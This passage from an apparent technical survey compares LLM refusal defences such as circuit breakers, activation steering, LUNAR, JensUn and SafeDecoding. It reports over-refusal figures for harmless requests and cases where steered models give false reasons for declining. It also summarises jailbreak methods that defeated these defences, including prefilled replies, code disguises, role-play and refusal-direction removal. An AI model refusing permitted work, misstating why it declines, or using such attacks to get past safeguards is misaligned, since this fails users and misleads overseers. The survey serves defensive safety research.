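Circuit breakers can block attacks that were not used in training, but they are less reliable on kinds of harm missing from the circuit breaker set. Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Every model did best on its own category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to the others better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

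The function-call tests concern models that act through other software. A function call is a structured instruction that a program carries out, such as one to send an email with a given recipient and text. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions of this kind. In the forced condition, the reply had to begin with a function name, so the model could not open with a refusal. Circuit breakers reduced compliance from 82% to 14%, while adding a safety instruction to the prompt reduced it only to 78%. With circuit breakers, the model's score on ordinary function calls rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

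Garbled output creates a different risk here because there may be no person reading it. The receiving program will probably reject a badly formed call with an error, but if the call is valid and only its contents are nonsense, the program might send a meaningless email to a real address. The tests counted compliance with the harmful request, so they would not have detected this.

Circuit breakers also worked on a model that accepts images. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels until the model agrees to a harmful request. On 133 harmful requests, this attack succeeded 91.0% of the time against the original model and 14.3% of the time against the model with circuit breakers. A prompt telling the model to refuse unsafe questions did not help, and the attack succeeded 96.2% of the time.

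The probes mentioned earlier, which halt the answer, came close to circuit breakers on some attacks.

### The dispute over harmless requests

Zou and colleagues tested over-refusal on harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The rise in blocked requests looks small on this test, from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

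Soon after the code and models became public, outside researchers tested the Llama-3 version on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming. The benchmark is meant to detect models that react to particular words. The refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5%.

The same researchers repeated the WildChat test on 200 conversations and got results close to the original. Llama-3 refused 5.5% without circuit breakers and 9% with them, while Claude 3 Opus refused 20%. On OR-Bench, however, Claude 3 Opus refused only 9%, far less than Llama-3 with circuit breakers.

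The WildChat replies explain much of this. Many of Claude's refusals had nothing to do with danger. For instance, it declined to write stories about copyrighted characters. The grader also sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal. WildChat is a reasonable guide to how often an average user gets blocked, but it contains few of the requests on which a safety intervention is most likely to make a mistake.

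The researchers suspected that circuit breakers had made the model more sensitive to alarming words. It refused to help someone with severe Covid symptoms who wanted treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused to respond to a remark about a neighbour who dealt drugs and liked explosives, whereas the original Llama-3 had offered sympathy.

Others defended the method by pointing out that the model still recognized harmful requests that contained no alarming words, including euphemisms and French translations, so it was doing more than matching vocabulary. They also argued that some of the OR-Bench requests are odd enough that a refusal seems tolerable, such as one asking how to install ordinary software without any illicit activity.

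The second defence is weaker than it looks. A model that refuses more of everything that sounds suspicious will also refuse more attacks, even if it gets no better at recognising harm. This could explain part of the fall in attack success. OR-Bench can't show how large that part is, and the sharp improvement against attacks that supply the opening of a reply or alter the model's representations is hard to explain by caution about words alone. But OR-Bench does show that people who ask legitimate questions about crime, drugs or weapons could be refused much more often with circuit breakers than the WildChat figure suggests.

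At least some of the new refusals were ordinary sentences. The model told one user that it could not give guidance on illegal or harmful activities. So circuit breaker training seems to have made the model more likely to refuse explicitly, as well as adding garbled output as a fallback, even though the retain set was supposed to keep the existing refusal behavior unchanged.

### Keeping a model on topic

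A company that deploys a shopping assistant may want it to turn down requests for poems or physics homework. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), a study from IBM, compares ways of doing this, including circuit breakers and trained refusals, on the same data.

Yunis and colleagues trained a model with each method, using examples of permitted and off-topic tasks. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to answer every off-topic request with "I cannot answer that." Circuit breakers instead pushed the representations of off-topic requests away from their original directions. Both versions had a system prompt with an instruction to refuse anything off topic. They then tested each version on types of off-topic request that had not appeared in training.

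The table gives results for Mistral-7B-Instruct in two settings. The permitted tasks involved classifying and writing text in the first, and solving math problems and working out the results of described functions in the second.

| | Unfamiliar off-topic requests rejected: text | Unfamiliar off-topic requests rejected: math | Score on permitted tasks: text | Score on permitted tasks: math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
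| System prompt only | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuned refusals | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

Circuit breakers rejected far more of the unfamiliar requests than fine-tuning did. In the text setting, fine-tuning did worse than the system prompt on its own, which suggests that the model had learned which particular tasks to refuse rather than the general rule. Fine-tuning gave better answers on permitted tasks, as expected, because it trained the model on correct answers, while circuit breakers were only meant to leave the model's behavior on those tasks unchanged.

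Circuit breakers usually generalized better than fine-tuning when the off-topic training examples covered only a few kinds of task. As the variety increased, fine-tuning matched and often outperformed them. Yunis and colleagues recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get.

They also compared each trained model's representations with the original's at each position in the prompt. Fine-tuning and DPO had changed little except the last few tokens before the reply, which resembles the shallowness that Qi and colleagues found in the opening words of replies, though here it is in the prompt. Circuit breakers had changed representations throughout the prompt. Yunis and colleagues suggest that such widespread changes are harder for an attacker to avoid. In their attack tests, circuit breakers held up better than fine-tuning, although no method came close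 to blocking everything. On unfamiliar off-topic requests, circuit breakers changed representations much less, but still more than fine-tuning did.

Circuit breakers were also much harder to set up. Small differences in the number of training steps could change performance substantially, and the best layers to target varied between models. Results became less stable with more training examples, possibly because making so many different representations perpendicular to their originals at once is difficult. These problems are compatible with Zou and colleagues' finding that their loss was more stable than the versions with random targets, since it is easier to train than RMU's loss but harder to train than a refusal.

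The rejection rates for circuit breakers include garbled replies. Yunis and colleagues counted a reply as a rejection if it opened with a phrase such as "cannot" or repeated the same pattern at least four times. In their sample output, a user asks for a short letter to their younger self, and the circuit-breaker model replies "words words TV, words TV" and then keeps repeating "TV". Garbling the reply to a harmful request at least withholds something dangerous, but this request was innocent, and the user only needed one plain sentence explaining that this was the wrong assistant for it.

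### Giving the interrupted model something to say

Zou and colleagues also suggested rerouting to a refusal direction or to the vector for the end-of-text token, but left both to future work. Rerouting to the end-of-text token should make the model stop writing, so the user would get an empty or truncated answer without garbled text. But nothing would mark the stop as deliberate, so the calling software would treat it as an ordinary ending.

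Several later methods have pursued the refusal target. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, trained with four terms:

loss = ½ |safe drift| − α |unsafe drift| − β (similarity among replies to unsafe requests) + γ (change in word probabilities on safe text)

Drift is the difference between the new model's representation and the original's. Minimizing this loss keeps safe representations where they are and pushes unsafe ones away, much as circuit breakers do. The important addition is the third term, which rewards the model for giving similar representations to all the text that follows unsafe requests, including both refusals and harmful answers. Since the first term holds the refusals in place, the harmful answers should move toward them. Yousefpour and colleagues included the third term so that the model would consistently reject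 such requests instead of producing random output.

This still describes a region of representation space, not a sentence, so the wording isn't guaranteed. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, another 2025 extension, uses a loss that separates harmful and harmless representations more clearly, which mainly improves the trigger.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, argue that garbled output makes circuit breakers impractical wherever users need a clear and timely refusal. Their alternative, DeepRefusal, goes back to training on the text of refusals, but makes the training harder by having the model, in effect, practise recovering from a jailbreak. They randomly remove the refusal direction from the model's representations at different layers and tokens. They also start some replies with part of a harmful answer, as Qi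 and colleagues did, and train the model to refuse anyway.

On Llama-3, DeepRefusal resisted two attacks better than circuit breakers did. One disguises the harmful request as a programming task, and it succeeded 45.7% of the time against circuit breakers but only 0.2% against DeepRefusal. The other removes a refusal direction calculated from the original model, and it succeeded 48.0% of the time against circuit breakers and 0.4% against DeepRefusal. On Mistral, however, the programming disguise succeeded more often against DeepRefusal (73.5%) than against circuit breakers (15.4%).

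All four models that Xie and colleagues tested also scored lower for conversation quality on MT-Bench with DeepRefusal than with circuit breakers. Llama-3 scored 5.94 with DeepRefusal and 6.79 with circuit breakers. Removing the refusal direction more often during training made the model refuse more harmless but suspicious-looking requests, from 28.5% when the direction was removed half the time to 49.5% when it was always removed. A model can give a readable refusal even deep into an attack, but these results don't show that it can do so without drawbacks or that a readable refusal is always the stronger defence.

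*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the assumption behind all of these methods, that a model's representations reveal harmful content even when the prompt hides it. Building on Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal, Chua, Wu and colleagues measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B before and during its reply. When an attack rewrote a request to sound innocent, the harmfulness signal was absent while the model read the prompt but strong while it wrote the answer. When an attack asked the model to play an unrestricted character, the harmfulness signal was present from the start and only the refusal signal was missing.

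When requests were disguised as code, however, the signal returned only moderately during the answer. This may be why the same kind of attack worked so well against circuit breakers on Llama-3 in the tests by Xie and colleagues, since a weak signal gives the circuit breaker less to react to.

HARC trains the two directions to become active together. On a harmful prompt, part of its loss is

loss = max(0, m − cos(h₁, harmfulness)) + max(0, m − cos(h₂, refusal))

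where h₁ is the representation at the end of the request, h₂ is the one just before the reply begins, and m is the level that each cosine should reach. If m were 0.5 and a jailbreak left the cosines at 0.7 and 0.1, the loss would be 0 + 0.4, and training would strengthen the refusal signal until it caught up. A similar term applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer. HARC also trains the model on the text of explicit refusals, so it specifies both the internal state and the words.

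Across four kinds of jailbreak, this cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Both models also refused fewer harmless requests than before. Circuit breakers had made Llama-3 refuse more of them, but that result came from a different test, OR-Bench.

Most of this research used open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, although Chua and colleagues also applied their method to models with 70 and 72 billion. Models that reason at length before answering are harder to protect, because harmful content may appear in the reasoning, the answer or both. *SAFEPATH* (2025) adapted circuit breakers to such models as a baseline, using training examples that contained both reasoning and an answer. If rerouting garbles the reasoning, the model has to write its answer from garbled text.

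## Steering and redirection: moving the model toward a refusal state

Unlike circuit breakers, steering and redirection move representations toward a state from which the model already writes something readable, usually a refusal. Steering does this while the model runs, and redirection trains a similar shift into the weights.

### Adding a direction

Activation steering can add the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues removed:

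x′ = x + c·r

Here x is the representation at a chosen layer and token position, r is the direction, and c sets the strength. An operator can switch steering on for one reply and off for the next.

Suppose the paper-boat model is choosing its first word. If no further layers follow, steering changes each token's score in proportion to how well the token's vector matches r. Say that r matches "I", the usual start of a refusal, and happens to match the fragment "ner" even better. The scores might then be:

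| Strength c | "Fold" (5) | "I" (2 + c) | "ner" (−6 + 2c) | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −4 | Instructions |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 | A refusal |
| 12 | 5 | 14 | 18 | Nonsense |

Real models are less tidy because more layers process the altered vector, but high strengths should generally produce nonsense. Each later layer rescales the vector to a standard size before processing it, so the prompt's share of the vector shrinks as c grows. If x has length 5 and is at a right angle to r, which has length 1, the cosine between x′ and r is c/√(25 + c²), which is 0.20 at a strength of 1, 0.71 at 5 and 0.995 at 50. At a strength of 50, the later layers receive nearly the same input for every prompt, which is also how RMU garbles text.

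### What happens as the strength rises

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few "features", each with its own direction and activation value. Theirs had 24,576 features, of which 32 were active at a time. To find a feature that controls refusal, they recorded which ones were active while the model refused a request for a Molotov cocktail manual, then tested candidates from that list.

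They steered by fixing the chosen feature's value at a constant. If the feature has direction f and its natural value is a, fixing it at 10 gives

x′ = x + (10 − a)·f

which is ordinary steering with a strength that adjusts to the prompt. Replies mostly began to change at values above 10.

| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | Fixed at 10 | Fixed at 12 | Safety prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
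| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| General knowledge score | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| Grade-school math score | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The requests in the first two rows come from the WildGuard benchmark, which includes harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Raising the steering setting from 10 to 12 increased correct refusals by about 5 percentage points and wrongful refusals by 28, and it halved the math score. A system prompt that told the model to consider safety blocked fewer single-turn harmful requests than steering did, but it did slightly better against multi-turn attacks and barely changed the knowledge and math scores.

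The steered model scored lower on the ability tests because it made more mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in its answers. On multiple-choice questions, it had become much more likely to pick option C. The method was meant to produce refusals, but here it caused silent degradation, in which a user with a math problem would get a wrong answer and no sign that a safety intervention had caused it.

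Steering a feature related to philosophy sometimes lowered the scores even further, and in one reply the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come more from this steering method than from anything specific to refusal. O'Brien and colleagues describe the steered model as coherent overall, but their main results include no measure of coherence.

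Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring the final stage. They steered Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers, at every layer and at strengths from 2 to 32. They marked each setting where more than 10% of the replies collapsed, for example into repeated tokens. Steering in the early layers often caused collapse, while steering in the middle layers gave the clearest control. A strength of 16 changed the model's behavior most with little collapse. Steering in random directions didn't change how often the model declined, so the refusals weren't just a result of disturbing the model.

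Their judge recorded only whether the model declined to answer, and they illustrated fluency and correctness with just a few examples. A reply could therefore have become clumsy or wrong well before it counted as collapsed. Steering had nearly the same effects with written reasoning on or off, with average correlations of 0.94 for questions the model should decline and 0.93 for those it should answer. The reasoning therefore gave little protection against steering, at least in this model.

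### Steering only when a detector fires

Since constant steering harms ordinary answers, several methods add a condition:

x′ = x + g·c·r

where g is 1 if a detector fires and 0 otherwise. CAST, one of the best-known, compares the representations with a stored pattern and adds the refusal direction if they match. AdaSteer instead adjusts the strength to each prompt, using signals of both harmfulness and refusal.

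The detector determines which users are affected by steering's side effects. In tests for *ALTSTEER*, CAST's threshold on Llama-3.1-8B flagged many ordinary math problems, and the model's score on grade-school math fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. AdaSteer barely changed Llama's score but cut Qwen2.5-7B's from 82.9% to 7.4%. These scores don't show whether the user would have seen a refusal, a wrong answer or garbled output.

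A standard over-refusal test could easily have missed the problem, because such tests check for mistakes about alarming words and CAST's detector had gone wrong on arithmetic. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CAST on the same Llama model with harmless requests that sound dangerous. The steered model refused only 5% of them, slightly fewer than the unsteered model.

The detector can also miss attacks. Across the seven kinds of jailbreak in the *TERM* tests, CAST raised the share of attacks that Llama resisted from 38% to 63%. It stopped every attempt in two of the categories and none of the attempts written in cipher. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the share only from 41% to 42%. When the detector misses an attack, the user gets whatever the unsteered model would have written, so it makes no difference how readable the steered refusal would have been.

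TERM itself, the method that Dang, Zhang and colleagues propose, has no target direction. It measures how widely the model's attention is spread over earlier tokens, compared with how it was spread while the model read the prompt. A lasting increase raises a control signal C between 0 and 1, and the program then rescales what one layer adds to the representation:

x′ = x + ω·(the layer's own update), with ω = 1 − βC, but never below −1

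Here β sets the sensitivity, and ω scales what the layer adds. If the layer would normally add (2, −1), an ω of 0.5 makes it add (1, −0.5), and an ω of −1 reverses the addition to (−2, 1). Without negative values of ω, the share of attacks that Llama resisted dropped from 97% to 42%.

At full strength, TERM blocked more attacks on average than CAST or AdaSteer and refused only 1.4% of the harmless requests. Judges rated its answers to ordinary instructions about equal to the unmodified model's. But, as with circuit breakers, the success rate doesn't show how many blocked attacks ended in a readable refusal. In an analysis of one type of attack, TERM moved the representations toward the refusal direction, which suggests that refusals were common but doesn't show how common.

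### Adding alternatives to a refusal

*ALTSTEER* combines a detector with two directions, so that the model refuses and then says something useful. The detector averages the cosine between the prompt's representation and the refusal direction over all layers, and triggers steering if the average is above zero. On Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 77% of harmful requests, and 96% of the requests it flagged were harmful. Detectors that used only one layer were unreliable, and on Qwen2.5-7B one fired on nearly every prompt.

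The refusal direction is the model's representation of harmful requests it refused minus its representation of harmful requests it answered. For the other direction, the researchers had the model refuse the same requests in two styles, first with a bare sentence and then with an explanation and a safe alternative. They subtracted the average representation of the bare refusals from that of the fuller ones, then removed any part that overlapped with the refusal direction.

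The strengths change as the model writes:

refusal strength = a(1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = b(1 + √(i/T))

where i is the number of the current token and T is the maximum length, set to 512. On Llama, a was 1.5 and b was 1.0. The refusal strength therefore starts at 1.5, falls to 0.75 by token 128 and reaches zero at the end, while the alternative strength rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and then 2.0. For the paper-boat model, the aim would be something like "I can't help with folding paper boats, but I can suggest a place to buy one."

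*ALTSTEER* raised the share of Llama's replies to harmful requests that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%. The share of those alternatives that were unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%, so replies with an unsafe alternative went from about 2% of the total to about 13%. Most of the extra alternatives were safe, but the model also had more chances to reveal something harmful after refusing. An evaluation that only counted refusals would record those harmful replies as successes.

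Steering toward alternatives alone was worse, with 24.9% of the alternatives unsafe, so starting with a refusal helped. Qwen2.5 already offered alternatives in nearly 90% of its replies, and its rate of safe alternatives stayed about the same with *ALTSTEER*. Math scores stayed close to the originals on both models. The main tests counted refusals, alternatives and unsafe content but did not measure coherence separately.

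The detector is also likely to be weaker against role-play jailbreaks, because it responds to the model's tendency to refuse, which Chua and colleagues found these jailbreaks can suppress. Most of the harmful requests in these tests were undisguised, so the results provide little evidence about whether the detector would trigger during such an attack.

### Redirection with LUNAR

In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a model so that particular questions lead to a refusal state by default. They wanted to remove facts from models, for instance when someone asks a company to delete their personal data. LUNAR directly tests whether an internal intervention with a meaningful target produces better text, although it wasn't built to block harmful requests.

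Many removal methods stop the model from giving the right answer without specifying what it should say instead. Shen and colleagues call the missing property controllability. A controllable model tells the user explicitly that it can't answer, in coherent language that fits the question. A stock refusal that ignores the question would meet only part of this definition.

LUNAR starts by calculating a redirection vector at one layer:

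r = mean(a for reference prompts) − mean(a for questions to forget)

where a is the output of the layer's feed-forward update. The reference prompts are ones that the model already declines. Shen and colleagues used either harmful requests or questions about invented things, such as the capital of a country with a nonsense name. Training then moves every forgotten question by the same vector and holds everything else still:

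loss on text to forget = |a_new − (a_original + r)|

loss on text to keep = |a_new − a_original|

Suppose the outputs for two forgotten questions are (3, 4) and (5, 4), which average (4, 4), and the reference prompts average (4, −2). The redirection vector is then (0, −6), and the new targets are (3, −2) and (5, −2). These targets are still 2 units apart, so later layers can distinguish the two questions and the refusal can mention what the user asked about. RMU would send both questions to a single point.

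Training changes one matrix, the last one in the layer's feed-forward step. Because that matrix acts linearly on its input, its best new values can be calculated exactly, but approximating them by ordinary training takes less compute.

To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues compared the model's replies with two sets of sentences, one expressing a lack of information and the other giving unrelated reasons, such as danger or ethics. They picked the layer whose replies were most like the first set and least like the second. A simpler test, which looks for a high probability of "I" as the first word, sometimes led to replies that just repeated "I". Optimizing a refusal signal without checking the whole sentence can therefore produce garbled output.

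### How well LUNAR's refusals held up

One test used invented contracts between invented companies, so that the model could know the facts only from the researchers' training. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B. Word overlap compares the model's replies with the correct answers, and refusal quality measures how close its replies are in meaning to a list of good refusals.

| Method | Overlap on forgotten facts | Overlap on kept facts | Refusal quality |
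|---|---|---|---|
| Training again without the facts | 0.341 | 1.000 | 0.355 |
| Gradient ascent (training against the right answers) | 0.507 | 0.866 | 0.353 |
| DPO with "I don't know" answers | 0.200 | 0.890 | 0.524 |
| LUNAR | 0.007 | 0.922 | 0.677 |

When asked for the date of a forgotten contract, the model trained with gradient ascent made up a date. So did the model that had never seen the contract, which shows that removing a fact doesn't by itself make a model reply that it doesn't know. The DPO model replied, "I'm not sure what you're asking." LUNAR's reply began "I cannot determine the effective date of the contract" and named both companies.

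LUNAR's advantage over DPO was smaller elsewhere. On Gemma-7B, refusal quality was 0.701 for LUNAR and 0.692 for DPO, though DPO damaged more of the facts the model was supposed to keep. The refusal quality score measures coherence only roughly, since an invented date still scores about 0.35. The comparison didn't include RMU or circuit breakers, so it is better evidence against methods that invent answers than against those that garble them.

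A meaningful target didn't always produce a readable refusal either. When Shen and colleagues combined LUNAR with LoRA, a less resource-intensive way to train the matrix, refusal quality on Qwen2-7B fell from 0.640 to 0.160. The model still withheld the forgotten facts and kept the others, so checking only forgetting and retention would have missed the change in what users saw.

Shen and colleagues also tried to break LUNAR with access to the model's weights. When they skipped the layers that LUNAR had altered, the refusals largely disappeared, but the right answers mostly didn't return. Llama gave false answers, including wrong dates and names and an interest rate of "22222222%", while Gemma produced garbled strings such as "Sab Sab Sab". Subtracting the redirection vector recovered nothing on Llama or Gemma and a little on Qwen. The researchers suggest that many different internal states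 lead to a refusal, while a precise fact depends on a specific one that is hard to reach again.

Parts of this approach should also work for harmful requests. Harmful prompts already worked as the reference set, and moving each representation by a fixed amount preserves more of the question than sending them all to one point. But each experiment removed a small set of related facts, so one average described them fairly well, whereas harmful requests span many subjects. Shen and colleagues tested paraphrased questions but no jailbreaks. Their robustness results also depend on answers that must be exact, such as dates, but instructions for making a weapon may still be dangerous with a few details missing.

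### Training a model to say it has no idea

Other removal methods specify the words the model should answer with. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents JensUn, which trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about the facts it should forget and to keep its original word probabilities on everything else.

The method differs from ordinary fine-tuning mainly in how it measures the gap between the model's output and the target. A common measure, the KL divergence, pushes hardest when the target is most unlikely. If q is the probability that the model gives to the target word, the total push on the logits is

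KL: 2(1 − q)

Jensen–Shannon: q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q)

JensUn uses Jensen–Shannon divergence. When training starts, the model almost never answers "No idea". When the probability q of that answer is 0.001, the KL push toward it is about 2.0 and the Jensen–Shannon push is about 0.007. A large early push can do lasting damage because nothing counteracts it to protect the model's other behavior until that behavior starts to change.

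Singh and colleagues tested this on 100 facts from five historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every one of many rewordings.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Forgotten facts still answered | Related facts still answered | Win rate against the original in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
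| KL divergence | 1% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| RMU | 12% | 59.1% | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

They attribute the KL version's low win rate largely to replies that repeated single tokens. A model can therefore learn to withhold the facts and still write garbled text in ordinary conversation.

This study measured coherence more directly than the others here, using a repetition score as well as the win rate. Both measures used ordinary requests, so they show damage to other conversations, not the quality of the blocked replies. Singh and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can hide such damage, because a model can still pick the right letter after it has lost the ability to write fluently. In their tests, the SimNPO method scored almost the same as JensUn on general knowledge but had a win rate of only 0.10.

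JensUn had a modest side effect on related questions it was supposed to leave alone. Of 4,000 answers to such questions, 4.2% contained refusal-style or degenerate text. The training target may contribute to this. JensUn repeats "No idea" to match the length of the original answer, so a long answer teaches the model to write a repeating string such as "No idea No idea No idea".

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, got a model to refuse without training it on any refusal text. They wrote multiple-choice questions about a person and trained the model to assign every option the same probability. With four options, an answer the model had given a 97% probability would fall to 25%. When they later asked open questions about the person, the model declined to answer 92.7% of the time. The refusals weren't entirely spontaneous, because the researchers adjusted the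 training until the model responded that it had no information.

They compared this with a method that trains on passages about other people, with those people's names replaced by the target's. The model trained that way gave New York City as the birthplace of Benedetto Varchi, an Italian historian. It also placed the German village of Rantzau, which it had not been trained to forget, in New York State, while the refusing model located the village correctly. False answers can therefore spread to related facts, and the user has no way to notice.

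Models that lacked the relevant knowledge invented dates in Shen and colleagues' contract test, but refused here. The models' earlier training may explain the difference. Shen and colleagues noticed that models often become worse at saying they don't know after fine-tuning, and theirs had been trained to give short, confident answers about contracts.

### Changing the stated reason

A model may refuse a question because it lacks the information to answer or because it shouldn't answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of closely matched questions. A set might include a request for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist and one for a real person's private number, with an answerable version of each. For each kind, they subtracted the average representation of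 the answerable versions from that of the refused ones.

The two resulting directions were far from separate. Across six models, their cosine peaked at between 0.70 and 0.79. If both directions have length 1 and the cosine is 0.75, the part they share has length 0.94 and the part specific to each has length 0.35. The two specific parts are also exact opposites, because each is half the difference between the directions:

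knowledge-specific part = (knowledge direction − safety direction) / 2

The direction shared by the two kinds of refusal, "I don't know" and "I shouldn't say", raised the probability of words such as "sorry". The difference between their directions separated words of uncertainty from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Adding this difference moves the model toward "I don't know", and subtracting it moves the model toward "I shouldn't say". The distinction emerged clearly only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the model selects refusal first and the reason for it afterward.

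They then steered with the specific parts, and the stated reason changed accordingly. They showed this for one matched pair of questions and gave no figure for how often it works, so the result shows that steering can change the reason but not that it can control it reliably.

Itai and colleagues found less overlap, with a cosine of 0.19 between their most effective knowledge and safety directions. They took the two kinds of question from unrelated datasets and compared directions from different layers, so some of the gap may reflect subject matter. Steering one kind of refusal still affected the other. Qwen3-4B gave an uncertain answer when asked who played a nonexistent character. After they subtracted the safety direction, it confidently named a made-up actress. An operator who reduces safety refusals this way may also make the model less likely to express uncertainty when it lacks the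 answer.

### Whether the reason is true

Steering leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the model can answer as before once the operator switches it off. A steered "I don't know" is therefore false whenever the unsteered model knows the answer. When Itai and colleagues added a direction for ambiguous questions, the model stopped giving a wrong date for an unspecified bill about the Pledge of Allegiance and asked which bill the user meant. That was a good reply because the question was unclear. But the same steering made the model decline more clear questions, where a request for clarification would wrongly imply that the question was ambiguous.

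Removal methods can make "I don't know" true, and further training can help test whether they have. Singh and colleagues retrained their models on related facts that didn't include the forgotten ones. The KL version went from answering 1% of the forgotten questions to answering 51%, so it had retained much of the knowledge. JensUn went from 0% to 23% after its usual 200 training steps, but only from 1% to 3% after 400. The answer "No idea" was therefore much closer to the truth in some models than in others, and a user couldn't have told which.

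Even when the model has lost the information, its explanation can be misleading. Sun and colleagues' model produced the reply "I couldn't find any information on a person named Wilhelm Wattenbach", which implies a search that never happened. LUNAR's replies cite a lack of access even when the redirection vector came from harmful prompts, because Shen and colleagues chose the layer partly to avoid any mention of danger. That explanation suits a deleted fact, but if a developer used the same settings to block instructions for a weapon, the reply would cite a lack of knowledge when the actual reason was a safety rule. A person reading the logs would then have trouble telling the block from an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge.

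## Logit suppression: lowering the chance of harmful words

Before the software draws the next token, logit suppression lowers the logits, or scores, of tokens that would begin or continue a harmful answer. It leaves the model's weights and representations unchanged, so an operator can add it to an existing model without retraining.

### What happens after a ban

Softmax makes the probabilities sum to one, so any probability that one token loses goes to the others. Suppose a jailbreak has worked on the paper-boat model, and the model's reply has only three possible first words, with logits of 4, 3 and 1.

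| Change to the logits | "Sure" (4) | "Here" (3) | "Sorry" (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Ban "Sure" | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Ban "Sure" and add 4 to "Sorry" | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Softmax redistributes the banned word's probability among the other words in proportion to the probabilities they already had. "Here" is still about 7.4 times as likely as "Sorry" after the ban, so the model will probably write "Here is how to fold a paper boat", which paraphrases the answer the operator wanted to block. To get a refusal, the operator also has to raise the score of "Sorry".

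A longer list of banned words doesn't fix this, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and most instructions can be worded in several ways. If the operator bans "fold", the model can write "crease" or "bend", or spell "fold" from smaller tokens. If the list covers those too, the model still has to choose among tokens that fit the sentence badly, and might produce "Take the sheet and sheet it in half". Suppression tends to produce a paraphrase while good alternatives remain and broken text once they run out. It produces a refusal only if refusal words were already likely or something else makes them more likely.

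### SafeDecoding

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed that words such as "I" and "Sorry" often remain among a model's most likely first words even when a jailbreak succeeds. Their defence, *SafeDecoding*, therefore makes such words more likely and harmful words less likely.

They first made a more cautious copy of the model, called the expert. They gave the original model 36 harmful requests, collected its replies, and used GPT-4 to keep only the explicit refusals. They then fine-tuned the copy on these refusals, which took less than a minute. The expert refuses too many harmless requests to be useful on its own. Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, scored 6.70 for conversation quality on MT-Bench, and its expert scored 3.46.

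When a request arrives, both models rank the possible next tokens. The software works down the two rankings until they have at least five tokens in common and discards the rest. It then combines the probabilities of the shared tokens:

P(token) = p_original + α(p_expert − p_original)

Finally, it rescales the results to sum to one. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which triples whatever change the expert made. With invented probabilities for the expert, the earlier example becomes:

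| | "Sure" | "Here" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| Expert | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Combined | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.830 |

Even the expert alone would open with "Sure" half the time, but the formula makes "Sorry" much more likely than "Sure". On a harmless request, the two models should mostly agree, so the formula changes little.

SafeDecoding adjusts token probabilities only for the first two tokens of the response, and then the original model continues normally. It stops there because the opening often determines whether a model refuses, and controlling every token would make the model slower and more cautious. With this limit, the time per token rose by 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2.

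The list of shared tokens can also lead to broken text. If the expert had been trained on refusals written in a different style from the original model's, its word choices would have drifted from that model's, and the two rankings might have shared mostly ungrammatical or meaningless tokens. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the expert on the original model's own refusals instead of public data.

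In tests on Vicuna, the method cut the success rate of optimized suffixes from 100% to 4%, and that of PAIR's rewritten requests from 88% to 4%. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell only from 6.70 to 6.63, while Llama-2's fell from 6.38 to 6.07. These were strong results for 2024, but the models are now several generations old, and the success rates were measured by searching the replies for refusal phrases.

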